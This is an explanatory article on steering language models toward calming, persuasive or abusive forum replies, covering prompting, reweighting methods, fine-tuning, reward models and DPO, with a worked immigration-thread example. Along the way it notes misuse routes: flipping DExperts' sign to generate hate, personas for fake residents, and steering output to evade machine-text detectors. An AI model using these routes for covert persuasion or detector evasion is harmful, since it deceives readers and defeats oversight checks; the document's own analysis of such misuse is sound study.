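# Steering language models to write persuasive and moderating replies: methods, evidence and misuse

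## What it means to steer a text generator

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, calculating at each step which words are likely to come next. Steering a model means changing the program, or the text it starts from, to make a chosen kind of reply more likely. The property that someone steers for, such as politeness, a political stance or an angry tone, is called an attribute. A forum's owner can steer a model to calm an abusive thread, a political campaign can steer the same model to win votes, and a covert operation can use it to fill a debate with posts from invented people.

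### How a model produces a reply

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a small case. The text so far is "So long and thanks for". Their model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws a word at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates afresh. Once "all" stands in the text, "the" becomes the favourite at 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The loop goes on until the model produces a special end mark. Because each word is a random draw, the same post can receive different replies on different runs. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.)

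Language models predict words, so they don't necessarily follow instructions, and early models often failed to. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Developers then trained models further on large collections of instructions paired with suitable responses, which made a response the most likely continuation of an instruction.

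Conditioning means making the probabilities depend on added information, such as an instruction, the thread above or facts about the reader. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply X, with words x₁ to xₙ, under a condition C as a product:

P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, C)

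C appears in every factor, so small changes to the factors multiply. If an instruction makes each word of a twenty-word reply 1.5 times as likely, the whole reply becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely.

### One post, three replies

Suppose someone writes in a town forum about immigrant families: "They get every new flat on Mill Road while our own kids wait. Send them back." Three operators separately give the same model this thread, each with a one-line instruction above it.

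The first operator moderates the forum and asks the model for a calming reply. The model writes that the waiting list is a real grievance, asks the poster to leave out remarks about who belongs in the town, and links to the council's housing page. The second operator works for a candidate and asks for a reply that will win votes. The model blames the council for building too little and mentions Thursday's election. The third operator wants to start a fight, so the model mocks the families and then mocks the poster for being too soft on them.

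Suppose also that all three replies begin "The families on Mill Road are". The table gives made-up probabilities for the next word as an illustration.

| Next word | Moderator's instruction | Campaigner's instruction | Troll's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| neighbours | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| waiting | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| parasites | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| all other words | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.65 |

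All three columns come from the same set of weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training. Only the text above the reply differs, and the instruction stops having an effect when the conversation ends.

### Where steering can act

An instruction is one way in, and there are three more. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, sort the methods by the point at which they intervene. In the forum they would look like this:

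- **Input.** The owner writes "reply calmly" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that sit in front of every user's message.
- **Word choice.** Just before each draw, a small program raises the logits, or raw scores, of courteous words.
- **Weights.** A developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of calm replies, until calm replies come without any instruction.
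- **Activations.** While the model is computing a reply, a program adds to its internal numbers a steering vector, a direction that goes with calm text.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare three of these methods by picturing a reply as a path across a landscape. Prompting changes the starting point, fine-tuning reshapes the ground, and changing the activations deflects the path along the way. They call only the last method "steering", whereas An and colleagues use the word for all four, which is handier when the purpose is the same throughout. Anyone with a chat window can change the input, but changing the activations requires access to the model's inner workings, which in practice usually means running a copy of it.

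Steering can also make text worse. Liang and colleagues require a steered text to have the desired attribute and still be fluent, varied and of some help to the reader. Their example of failure is advice on growing tomatoes that stays on topic but reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow". Failure can be harder to notice in a moderator's reply, which may be perfectly polite but ignore what the poster said about the flats.

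### Persuasion and manipulation

The campaigner's reply is an attempt at persuasion, which in the broad sense means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that damages the person's decision-making. Under this division, deception, which means planting false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, and threats count as coercion rather than persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

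Writers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which makes manipulation its opposite. The wide sense, which covers any change of attitude however it is produced, suits the experiments better because a questionnaire records that an attitude changed but not how. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", even though their subject is manipulation. They count the manipulative cues in the model's messages separately.

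El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the division is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client about their body in the same session. The campaigner in the forum could quote a true figure for last year's building and leave out that the year before was much better. Every sentence would be accurate, but people would still disagree about whether the reader had a fair chance to judge.

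### Moderation and counterspeech

*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) defines moderation as the governance of a community so that members can cooperate and abuse stays down. It illustrates the lack of moderation with an editorial on the Iraq War that the *Los Angeles Times* posted in 2005 for any reader to rewrite. The editorial went up on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had overrun it with obscenities and pornography. The EU's Digital Services Act, whose opening articles are reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines "content moderation" more narrowly as what service providers do, by hand or automatically, to detect and deal with illegal content or breaches of their terms, including demoting posts.

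The calm reply on Mill Road counts as moderation in Grimmelmann's broad sense, although it doesn't demote or remove any posts. It most closely resembles counterspeech, which is a reply that challenges a hateful or abusive post or tries to calm the exchange, while leaving the post in place. *Thou shalt not hate* (2018) prefers counterspeech to silence, deleting posts or suspending accounts, and public education because it does not limit anyone's speech. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) found that the literature most often defines counterspeech as a non-aggressive response that relies on credible evidence, factual arguments and other points of view. Some researchers add that it should discourage further hate or change what people think, which makes successful counterspeech a form of persuasion too.

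Choosing whom a reply should persuade is a separate decision. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) distinguishes replies by speaker, strategy, recipient and purpose. The recipient may be the person who wrote the post, the people it attacks or the bystanders. A reply could reassure the families on Mill Road and leave the person who wrote the post as angry as before, and an experiment that questioned only that person would record a failure.

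### Why the subject is dual-use

Researchers on language technology define dual use either narrowly or broadly. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. A troll who takes over a moderator's model fits this definition. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) follows an older definition that also includes unintended harm, so it covers harm the moderator causes by accident. Two respondents to van Miltenburg's survey worried about bots that crowd online communities and make sincere human contact harder to find, and a forum full of well-meant automatic replies could have the same effect.

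His respondents also named persuasive text, which can help people quit smoking or lead them into harmful behaviour. Two of the 23 saw nothing particular to text generation in this, and one brought up matches and hammers. Any tool can do harm, but a text generator differs in how easily an operator can switch it from helpful to harmful use. On Mill Road, one line of instruction separates the calming reply from the abusive one, and the operator can repeat either a thousand times.

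The formula for a steered reply includes the operator's words, as C, but has no term for the operator's motive. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, which can help in the troll's case because the abuse is visible in the text. But the campaigner's reply would read the same whether a neighbour, a party or a foreign government had ordered it. Researchers are aware of the problem in a general way. In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues with 48 complete responses, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. The survey drew on volunteers, who probably care more about the issue than their colleagues do.

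### How experiments measure an effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether the campaigner's reply changes minds. They ask 1,000 townspeople how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the town should house more immigrant families. They randomly assign 500 to read the reply and the other 500, the control group, to read a text about parking. Then everybody answers the question again. Average agreement rises from 40 to 47 among those who read the reply and from 40 to 42 in the control group, perhaps because of something in that week's news. The effect of the reply is the difference between the two increases, 5 points. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

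The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had the comparison groups chat about autumn, so their result includes the whole effect of the political conversation. They also converted answers into a hypothetical vote and reported the change in the share of people in favour. This figure is also in percentage points, but it differs from a change in average agreement, which can rise by five points without anyone switching from no to yes.

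Studies that use different questionnaires often report effects in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers divide the effect by it. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that is enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. When people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same 5-point effect is 0.5 standard deviations.

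A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved the result. In the Mill Road study, with 500 people in each group and a spread of 25 points, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. With 100 people in each group, it would run from about −2 to 12, so the data would be compatible with no effect. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

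The same arithmetic applies to survey experiments and field experiments. In a survey experiment, recruited participants read a text or talk to a chatbot as part of the study. A field experiment takes place where people are already posting, chatting or voting, and many of them may never see the message. If the campaigner's reply moves its readers by 5 points but only one townsperson in ten opens the thread, the average effect on the town is half a point. Velez and colleagues write that survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is taking place. Such studies could overstate a chatbot's influence, since few users raise any given political topic unprompted. They could also understate it, since an everyday chatbot is familiar to its users, may draw on what it has stored about them, and can repeat its arguments over weeks.

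How much can a steered reply change what people think or do, and how much of that change would still occur if nobody had arranged for them to read it? The answers may differ for moderators, campaigners and trolls.

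## Steering by context and by reweighting word choices

Whether a steered reply calms or persuades anyone depends first on how closely the operator can control what the model writes. Operators now usually steer a chatbot by adding text to its input. They can also reweight its next-word probabilities, which was mainly a research method from 2019 to 2021 but still has some uses. Neither method changes the model's trained weights.

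### Control codes

Early language models often failed to follow instructions, so researchers looked for a more dependable signal. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text in which every passage began with a code for its source. Amazon reviews began with "Reviews", for example, and posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice began with "Legal". The model learned p(text | code), the formula for a conditioned reply with the code in place of C.

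The same opening words led to different texts under different codes. After "My neighbor is", the code "Relationships" produced a complaint about a jerk next door, while "Legal" produced a neighbour threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool. Users could also combine codes. Adding a rating of 1.0 to "Reviews" produced a review from an angry customer, while 5.0 produced one from a delighted customer. The code "Opinion" came from r/changemyview, a forum where people post a view and invite others to change it.

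Codes controlled a text's style better than its accuracy. A web address could serve as a code. One dated September 2007 that mentioned a meeting with the British prime minister produced a news report about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. Bush was president then, but Blair had left office that June.

The developers also had to choose the codes before training. A forum owner who wanted a code for calming replies would have had to collect and label such replies and train the model again, which originally took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020), an early attempt to generate arguments to specification, used less computation by starting from the finished CTRL model and adapting it to codes several tokens long. The model's first argument for a code was usually just a very short phrase.

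### Worked examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and showed that users could steer it without any codes. In few-shot prompting, the user writes worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and ends with an unfinished one. A moderator would paste in pairs of angry posts and calm replies, then add the Mill Road post and leave the reply blank. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

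Adding examples to the prompt improved GPT-3's results, though sometimes only slightly. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with an instruction alone, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several.

Like an instruction, the examples work only while they remain in the prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets this method as pattern completion, in which the most likely continuation after twenty calm replies is another calm reply. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still treats why it works as an open research question. One drawback is that the model picks up everything the examples have in common. If all twenty replies open with "Thanks for raising this", the next one probably will too.

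### System prompts, personas and retrieved material

Later training made examples less necessary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its replies, with particularly improving zero-shot prompting, which uses no examples. An operator can now describe the reply in the system prompt instead. Liang and colleagues distinguish explicit control, where someone asks for a humorous or Shakespearean tone, from implicit control, where a standard applies even though nobody in the conversation mentions it. For example, a customer-service bot should stay cheerful whether or not the customer asks it to, and an operator can write that standard into the system prompt.

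A persona is a system prompt that describes a speaker, for instance "You are a retired bus driver who has lived on Mill Road for forty years". That one sentence affects the reply's vocabulary, its opinions and the kind of experience it draws on, because these go together in the texts the model learned from. A covert operation can make one model pose as a hundred different residents by changing that sentence.

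Personalization works the same way. A program looks up the reader's earlier posts or a stored profile and pastes the relevant facts into the context, such as that the reader rents from the council and has two children at school. The model processes these facts like any other words in C.

The added text can also be evidence. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a counterspeech system called FIRE that relies almost entirely on retrieved context. A small search model searches a store of annotated hateful posts for those most similar to a new post. Given these examples, a language model identifies whom the new post attacks, why, and which of five categories it belongs to: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanization or non-factual hate. It also writes a query for a web search. The program runs the search only for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies,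 since looking up facts is of little use against an expression of disgust. A second language model then writes the reply using the post, the analysis, the examples and any search results.

The claim "They get every new flat on Mill Road" can be checked, so FIRE would presumably look for the council's figures. Nath and colleagues trained only the search model for the task, not the two language models, which are small, with 1.7 billion weights each. When they checked 100 retrievals by hand, 92% of the evidence came from institutional or mainstream sources. The remaining 8% matters in a forum because one bad source can discredit the moderator.

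Steering by context has limits. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* that ordinary language is vague about amounts, so it is hard to ask for a reply that is, say, 30% more formal. Prohibitions can also backfire, since the instruction "do not mention cats" puts cats into the context and may make the model more likely to mention them. A moderator who tells a model "do not call anyone a racist" runs the same risk.

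### Reweighting with Bayes' rule

Reweighting replaces the vague instruction with a number. Suppose that a model without any special instruction has read the Mill Road thread and written "The families on Mill Road are". Suppose also that only three words can come next: "neighbours" with a probability of 0.2, "waiting" with 0.5 and "parasites" with 0.3. The moderator wants to know how likely each word would be if the model wrote only civil replies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the answer:

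p(word | text, civil) = p(word | text) × p(civil | text, word) / p(civil | text)

The factor p(civil | text, word) is a civility score. It is the chance that the finished reply will be civil if this word comes next. The denominator is the same for every word, so a program can leave it out and rescale the results until they add up to 1. Many methods also raise the score to a power w, which sets the strength of the steering:

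p(word | text, civil) ∝ p(word | text) × p(civil | text, word)^w

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Let the civility scores be 0.9 for "neighbours", 0.6 for "waiting" and 0.05 for "parasites". At w = 1 the products are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.015. Dividing each by their sum, 0.495, gives the new probabilities. That sum is the denominator the program left out, which is the 49.5% chance that the reply would have turned out civil without steering.

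| Next word | Before steering | Civility score | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbours | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| waiting | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| parasites | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

"Parasites" drops from almost one draw in three to one in 33 at w = 1, and to about one in 460 at w = 2. Because the model gave "waiting" a high probability from the start, it remains the most likely word until w passes about 2.3, when "neighbours" overtakes it. If the moderator keeps raising w, the score eventually outweighs the model's estimate of which word fits, and the text becomes unnatural.

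Only w = 1 follows from Bayes' rule. For this reason, *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) deliberately omits a strength setting, though one would be easy to add. Dekoninck and colleagues object that other values of w have no clear meaning as probabilities. The objection is correct, but the civility score is only an estimate, so even w = 1 is approximate in practice.

Errors in the score carry over into the reply. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) warn in *DExperts* that automatic classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. A moderator who steered with such a classifier could get replies that never mention the immigrant families.

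### Where the scores come from

A typical vocabulary has more than 20,000 tokens, so running a classifier on each one before every word would be far too slow. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published four ways to avoid this.

| Method | Source of the score | Extra work for each word | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Word list or one-layer classifier | 3 to 10 rounds of correction inside the model | Internal activations |
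| GeDi | Small model with two opposite codes | Two parallel runs of the small model | Output probabilities |
| FUDGE | Classifier for unfinished texts | Scores for the 200 likeliest words | Output probabilities |
| DExperts | Two small models with opposite training | One run of each small model | Output probabilities |

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, which steers a model by changing its activations, the numbers it has stored about the text so far, rather than by scoring words one by one. A very small classifier uses the activations to estimate whether the text has the wanted attribute. The program then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise that estimate most. It moves them a little in that direction, repeats this several times and has the model recompute the next-word probabilities.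 On its own, this process soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier, so Dathathri and colleagues added a second adjustment that pulls the text towards what the unsteered model would have written. With the controls set to "negative", their model described the potato as "a pretty bad idea" that can make people fat and even kill them.

This correction is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed it on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each token took 0.060 seconds with the model alone and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. A text of 256 tokens therefore took about 13 minutes with PPLM instead of 15 seconds. With GeDi, their own method, it took 24 seconds.

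GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, also uses control codes. Keskar and colleagues had already used Bayes' rule to estimate which source a given sentence most resembled, though the results were fragile. Deleting the full stop after "Global warming is a lie" changed the top answer from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. GeDi applies the same idea to each possible next word. It runs a small model once with a code for the wanted attribute and once with a code for its opposite. If the text so far is equally likely under both codes, and the small model gives "neighbours" a probability of 0.18 under "civil" and 0.02 under "uncivil", the civility score is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02), or 0.9. Two runs are enough to score the whole vocabulary, because each gives a probability for every token.

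The comparison also removes a side effect of the training data. Krause and colleagues' small model learned positive and negative tone from film reviews, and when it wrote by itself it tended to write film reviews whatever the prompt. A word like "cinematic" is likely under both codes, so the comparison does not favor it.

FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the whole text will have a given attribute, which is the probability that Bayes' rule requires. Yang and Klein made the training data by taking texts whose attribute they knew and cutting each one off after every word. In one test, the program had to write a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which left "clear" for the tenth syllable. In moderation, a reply beginning "I understand why" could likewise score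 well before anything polite has appeared. To save time, Yang and Klein score only the 200 most likely words, which is one reason they cannot guarantee the result.

DExperts needs no classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on comments that annotators had judged harmless, and another, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. At each step the program adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the main model:

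steered logits = z + a(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, while a sets the strength. Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so each word's probability is multiplied by (p⁺ / p⁻)^a and then rescaled. If the two small models were perfect models of civil and uncivil text, this ratio would be proportional to the odds of a civil reply, p / (1 − p), whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability p itself. Odds exaggerate differences, since scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become odds of 9 and 1.5. In the Mill Road example, a = 1 would give "neighbours" 0.70, "waiting" 0.29 and "parasites" 0.006, a stronger push than w = 2 gives in the table.

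The small models can be trained with little data and computing time. Liu and colleagues still reduced toxicity substantially when they cut the toxic training set to about 650 comments, and training on those comments took about three minutes on one graphics processor. They also recognise that anyone can use the method to produce hateful text. This only requires changing the sign of a, which swaps the expert and the anti-expert.

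None of these methods can guarantee that every reply will be civil, and neither can prompting or fine-tuning. Banning particular words keeps them out but distorts the rest of the text, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Suppose half of a model's replies begin with "You" and half with "We", and a banned insult follows in 90% of the "You" replies but none of the "We" replies. Only about 9% of the replies without the insult begin with "You". But a program that blocks the insult when it comes up still begins half of all replies with "You", and must finish those sentences in some unusual way. The exact solution is rejection sampling, which draws complete replies until one passes the test. If one reply in a thousand passes, this takes a thousand drafts on average. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of drafts needed by first prompting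 or training the model to pass more often.

### Combining attributes

A moderator's reply should be civil, brief and about housing. If these attributes are independent of each other given the text, a program can combine them by multiplying their scores for each word, or by adding the logarithms of those scores. Yang and Klein did this for verse, using separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

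Dekoninck and colleagues extended the idea to system prompts. They ran the same model under several prompts and combined the resulting next-word probabilities in a formula, a method they call model arithmetic. If M is the plain model and M_formal is the model prompted to be formal, then 2M_formal − M gives more formal text than the prompt alone. They also prompted the model to write like a child and subtracted 0.6 times the same model prompted to write like an adult. The subtraction changed its one-sentence fairy tale from one about a princess and a dragon to one about a unicorn that "pooped ice cream".

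Adding two styles works less well when they share few words. An equal mixture averages the logarithms of a word's two probabilities, which gives their geometric mean. A word with a probability of 0.4 in one style and 0.0001 in the other therefore gets about 0.006 before rescaling and practically disappears. To address this, Dekoninck and colleagues introduced a "union", which takes the larger of the two probabilities. They tested it on a speaker meant to be both human and alien. A single prompt asking for both produced only an alien, and adding the two styles produced a mostly human speaker. The union produced a mixture of the two, a speaker who greeted its "fellow human" and then mentioned "my fellow beings" from another Earth.

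Each term in a formula requires another run of the model. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce some of the added time by using a part of the formula that needs little compute to propose several words ahead, then using the more compute-intensive parts to check those words together. For one combination of four models, this reduced the average from 4 runs per token to 1.44 and roughly halved the time.

The assumption that attributes are independent often fails. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a formal reply in a child's tone. Children's language is informal, so the second request partly cancels the first. In logits, the formal style might add 2 points to the word "therefore" and the child's style subtract 1.5, leaving a gain of half a point. When attributes are similar, the program counts what they share twice, so "friendly" and "civil" on Mill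 Road could together yield a reply so sweet that it reads as mockery.

Yang and colleagues respond with a multiplier for each word that depends on how likely the word is under each attribute. In the version they tested, it ranges only from about 2.4, for a word that the attribute makes certain, to 3, for a word that the attribute almost rules out. The effect was correspondingly small. With deliberately conflicting prompts, the average score for positive tone was 0.556, compared with 0.533 for simple addition. Overlap therefore remains a problem, and Yang and colleagues add that it is also difficult to write one prompt that covers many attributes.

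### Why instructions replaced most reweighting

Researchers designed the methods of 2019 to 2021 for models such as GPT-2, which had no instruction training. Instruction training later removed most of the need for them. A single system prompt can specify a reply that accepts the grievance about the waiting list, rejects the remark about the families and stays under eighty words. Reweighting would need a classifier or a pair of small models, plus training data, for each of these three requirements. It would also have trouble with the first two, because agreeing with one half of a post and rejecting the other depends more on the argument of the whole reply than on any single word. Reweighting also requires access to the model's probabilities.

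Companies don't always reveal the probabilities their models assign to each possible next token. When Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI's API showed them the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they could choose only among these. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) could see only the top five for GPT-3.5.

This later paper also applied the DExperts formula to chat training, replacing the civil and toxic models with a small chat model and the same model before its chat training. The difference between their logits represents what the training changed, and the program adds it to the logits of a large model without chat training. With Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, a pair with 7 billion weights each closed an average of 88% of the gap, across several tests, between the 70-billion model without chat training and its official chat version.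 The models had to share a vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. It used a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights each to steer a larger Llama 3.1 model without chat training. The combination consistently did better than either the Llama model or the small chat model alone.

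Reweighting is also useful for attributes that are easier to detect than to describe. Dekoninck and colleagues used a classifier that detects machine-written text to steer a model away from text the classifier would flag, so that the output looked more like a person's. Few people could write an instruction that does this reliably, and the result would clearly be useful to anyone running a covert operation.

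However, steering a large model with two small ones adds computation to every reply, because all three models must run for each token. A developer who can change the large model's weights can instead train it once and then run only that model for each token.

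## Steering by training and by changing internal activations

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit examples of the wanted replies or judgements about which replies are better. Changing the activations takes less preparation and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a post x and a reply y that the developer would have liked the model to write. For each pair, the program calculates a loss, which is high when the model gives the reply a low probability:

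loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives the three words of "Rents are rising" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22, or about 3.2. The program then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. The word "are" influences these changes most because it was the least likely.

The sum includes only the words of the reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers leave out the prompt so that the model learns to write responses and not users' messages. Without this step, a moderation model would also be trained to write the abusive posts in its prompts.

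Instruction training uses the same loss as the original training but makes smaller changes to the model's weights. For OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each change, fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. Soon after ChatGPT's release, 10,000 human-written examples were enough for state-of-the-art instruction training, but Lambert now suggests about a million prompts for a general-purpose model. Training a model only to write calmer forum replies presumably takes far fewer.

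Developers often train a model without changing all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update changes about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A have a rank of 8, meaning they pass the signal through only eight numbers, LoRA trains 65,536.

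A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, or lists of numbers, added in front of the vectors that represent the user's words. Training adjusts these added vectors with the same loss as before but leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words, so people usually can't read a soft prompt as text. A learned prefix works similarly but supplies vectors at every layer of the model. Both resemble CTRL's control codes, except that a developer can add them after the main training. One copy of a model can therefore serve both a moderator and a campaigner, with a different prefix for each.

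### Reward models

It's often easier to say which of two replies is calmer than to write an ideal one. A reward model turns such choices into scores. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a post and its reply. They then train it on pairs in which an annotator chose one reply, y_c, and rejected the other, y_r. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

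P(y_c preferred to y_r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

Scores of 2 and 0 give a predicted probability of 0.88 that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring reply. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same probability, since only the difference counts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the annotator's actual choice. It's 0.13 if the annotator preferred the higher-scoring reply and 2.13 if they preferred the other one.

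Annotators often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. On Mill Road, one annotator may find it calming to acknowledge the poster's grievance, while another sees this as a concession to abuse. The question annotators are asked also determines which attribute the reward model learns to score. A campaign could train the reward model in exactly the same way by asking annotators which reply makes them more likely to vote for its candidate, or by using replies that changed people's answers in an earlier survey.

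### Training against a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a program changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Korbak and colleagues explain that the reward can't be the only goal, because a model gets the highest average reward by always writing the single best-scoring reply to a given post. The model would collapse to that one reply even if the scores perfectly matched what people want.

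Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × drift

The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the replies that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of drifting. The new model that maximizes the objective has a simple form:

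p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the original model has only two possible replies to the Mill Road post, a curt one with probability 0.9 and a calm one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. At β = 1, the products are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. Halving β to 0.5 halves the penalty for drifting from the original model. The products become 0.9 and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, and the probabilities become about 0.14 and 0.86.

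At β = 1, writing only the calm reply would be worse than leaving the model unchanged:

| Share of calm replies | Average reward | Drift | Reward minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (original model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% (optimum) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

To prove this, let p* be the distribution in the formula and Z the sum the formula divides by, which is 1.64 in the example. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p_new and p*. Z doesn't depend on the new model and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when p_new equals p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that researchers who treat control as an inference problem already knew the result.

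Korbak and colleagues note that this is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting estimate and the reward as the evidence. It matches the reweighting formula with its civility score if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is civil. Then exp(r/β) is that probability raised to the power 1/β, so 1/β corresponds to the strength w. FUDGE applies the rule before each word, rejection sampling applies it to finished drafts, and reinforcement learning trains the result into the model's weights.

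The formula describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the drift reaches a limit. Korbak and colleagues use the formula to separate two kinds of failure: training may fall short of the optimum, or the optimum may be wrong because the reward model scores the wrong things. For instance, if annotators reward length, a moderator's model will lecture people, and further training will make the lectures longer.

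### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a post, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that a program can calculate directly from the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies:

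loss = −log σ(β log(p_new(y_c | x) / p_old(y_c | x)) − β log(p_new(y_r | x) / p_old(y_r | x)))

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same function as in the reward model. In the example at β = 1, the probability of the calm reply rose from 0.10 to 0.45, a log-ratio of 1.51, and that of the curt reply fell from 0.90 to 0.55, a log-ratio of −0.49. The difference between the log-ratios is 2, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

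This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and the gap can widen while both replies become less likely. Suppose the calm reply's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the curt one's from 0.90 to 0.01. The loss decreases, but 94% of the probability is now on replies that no annotator compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is still unclear.

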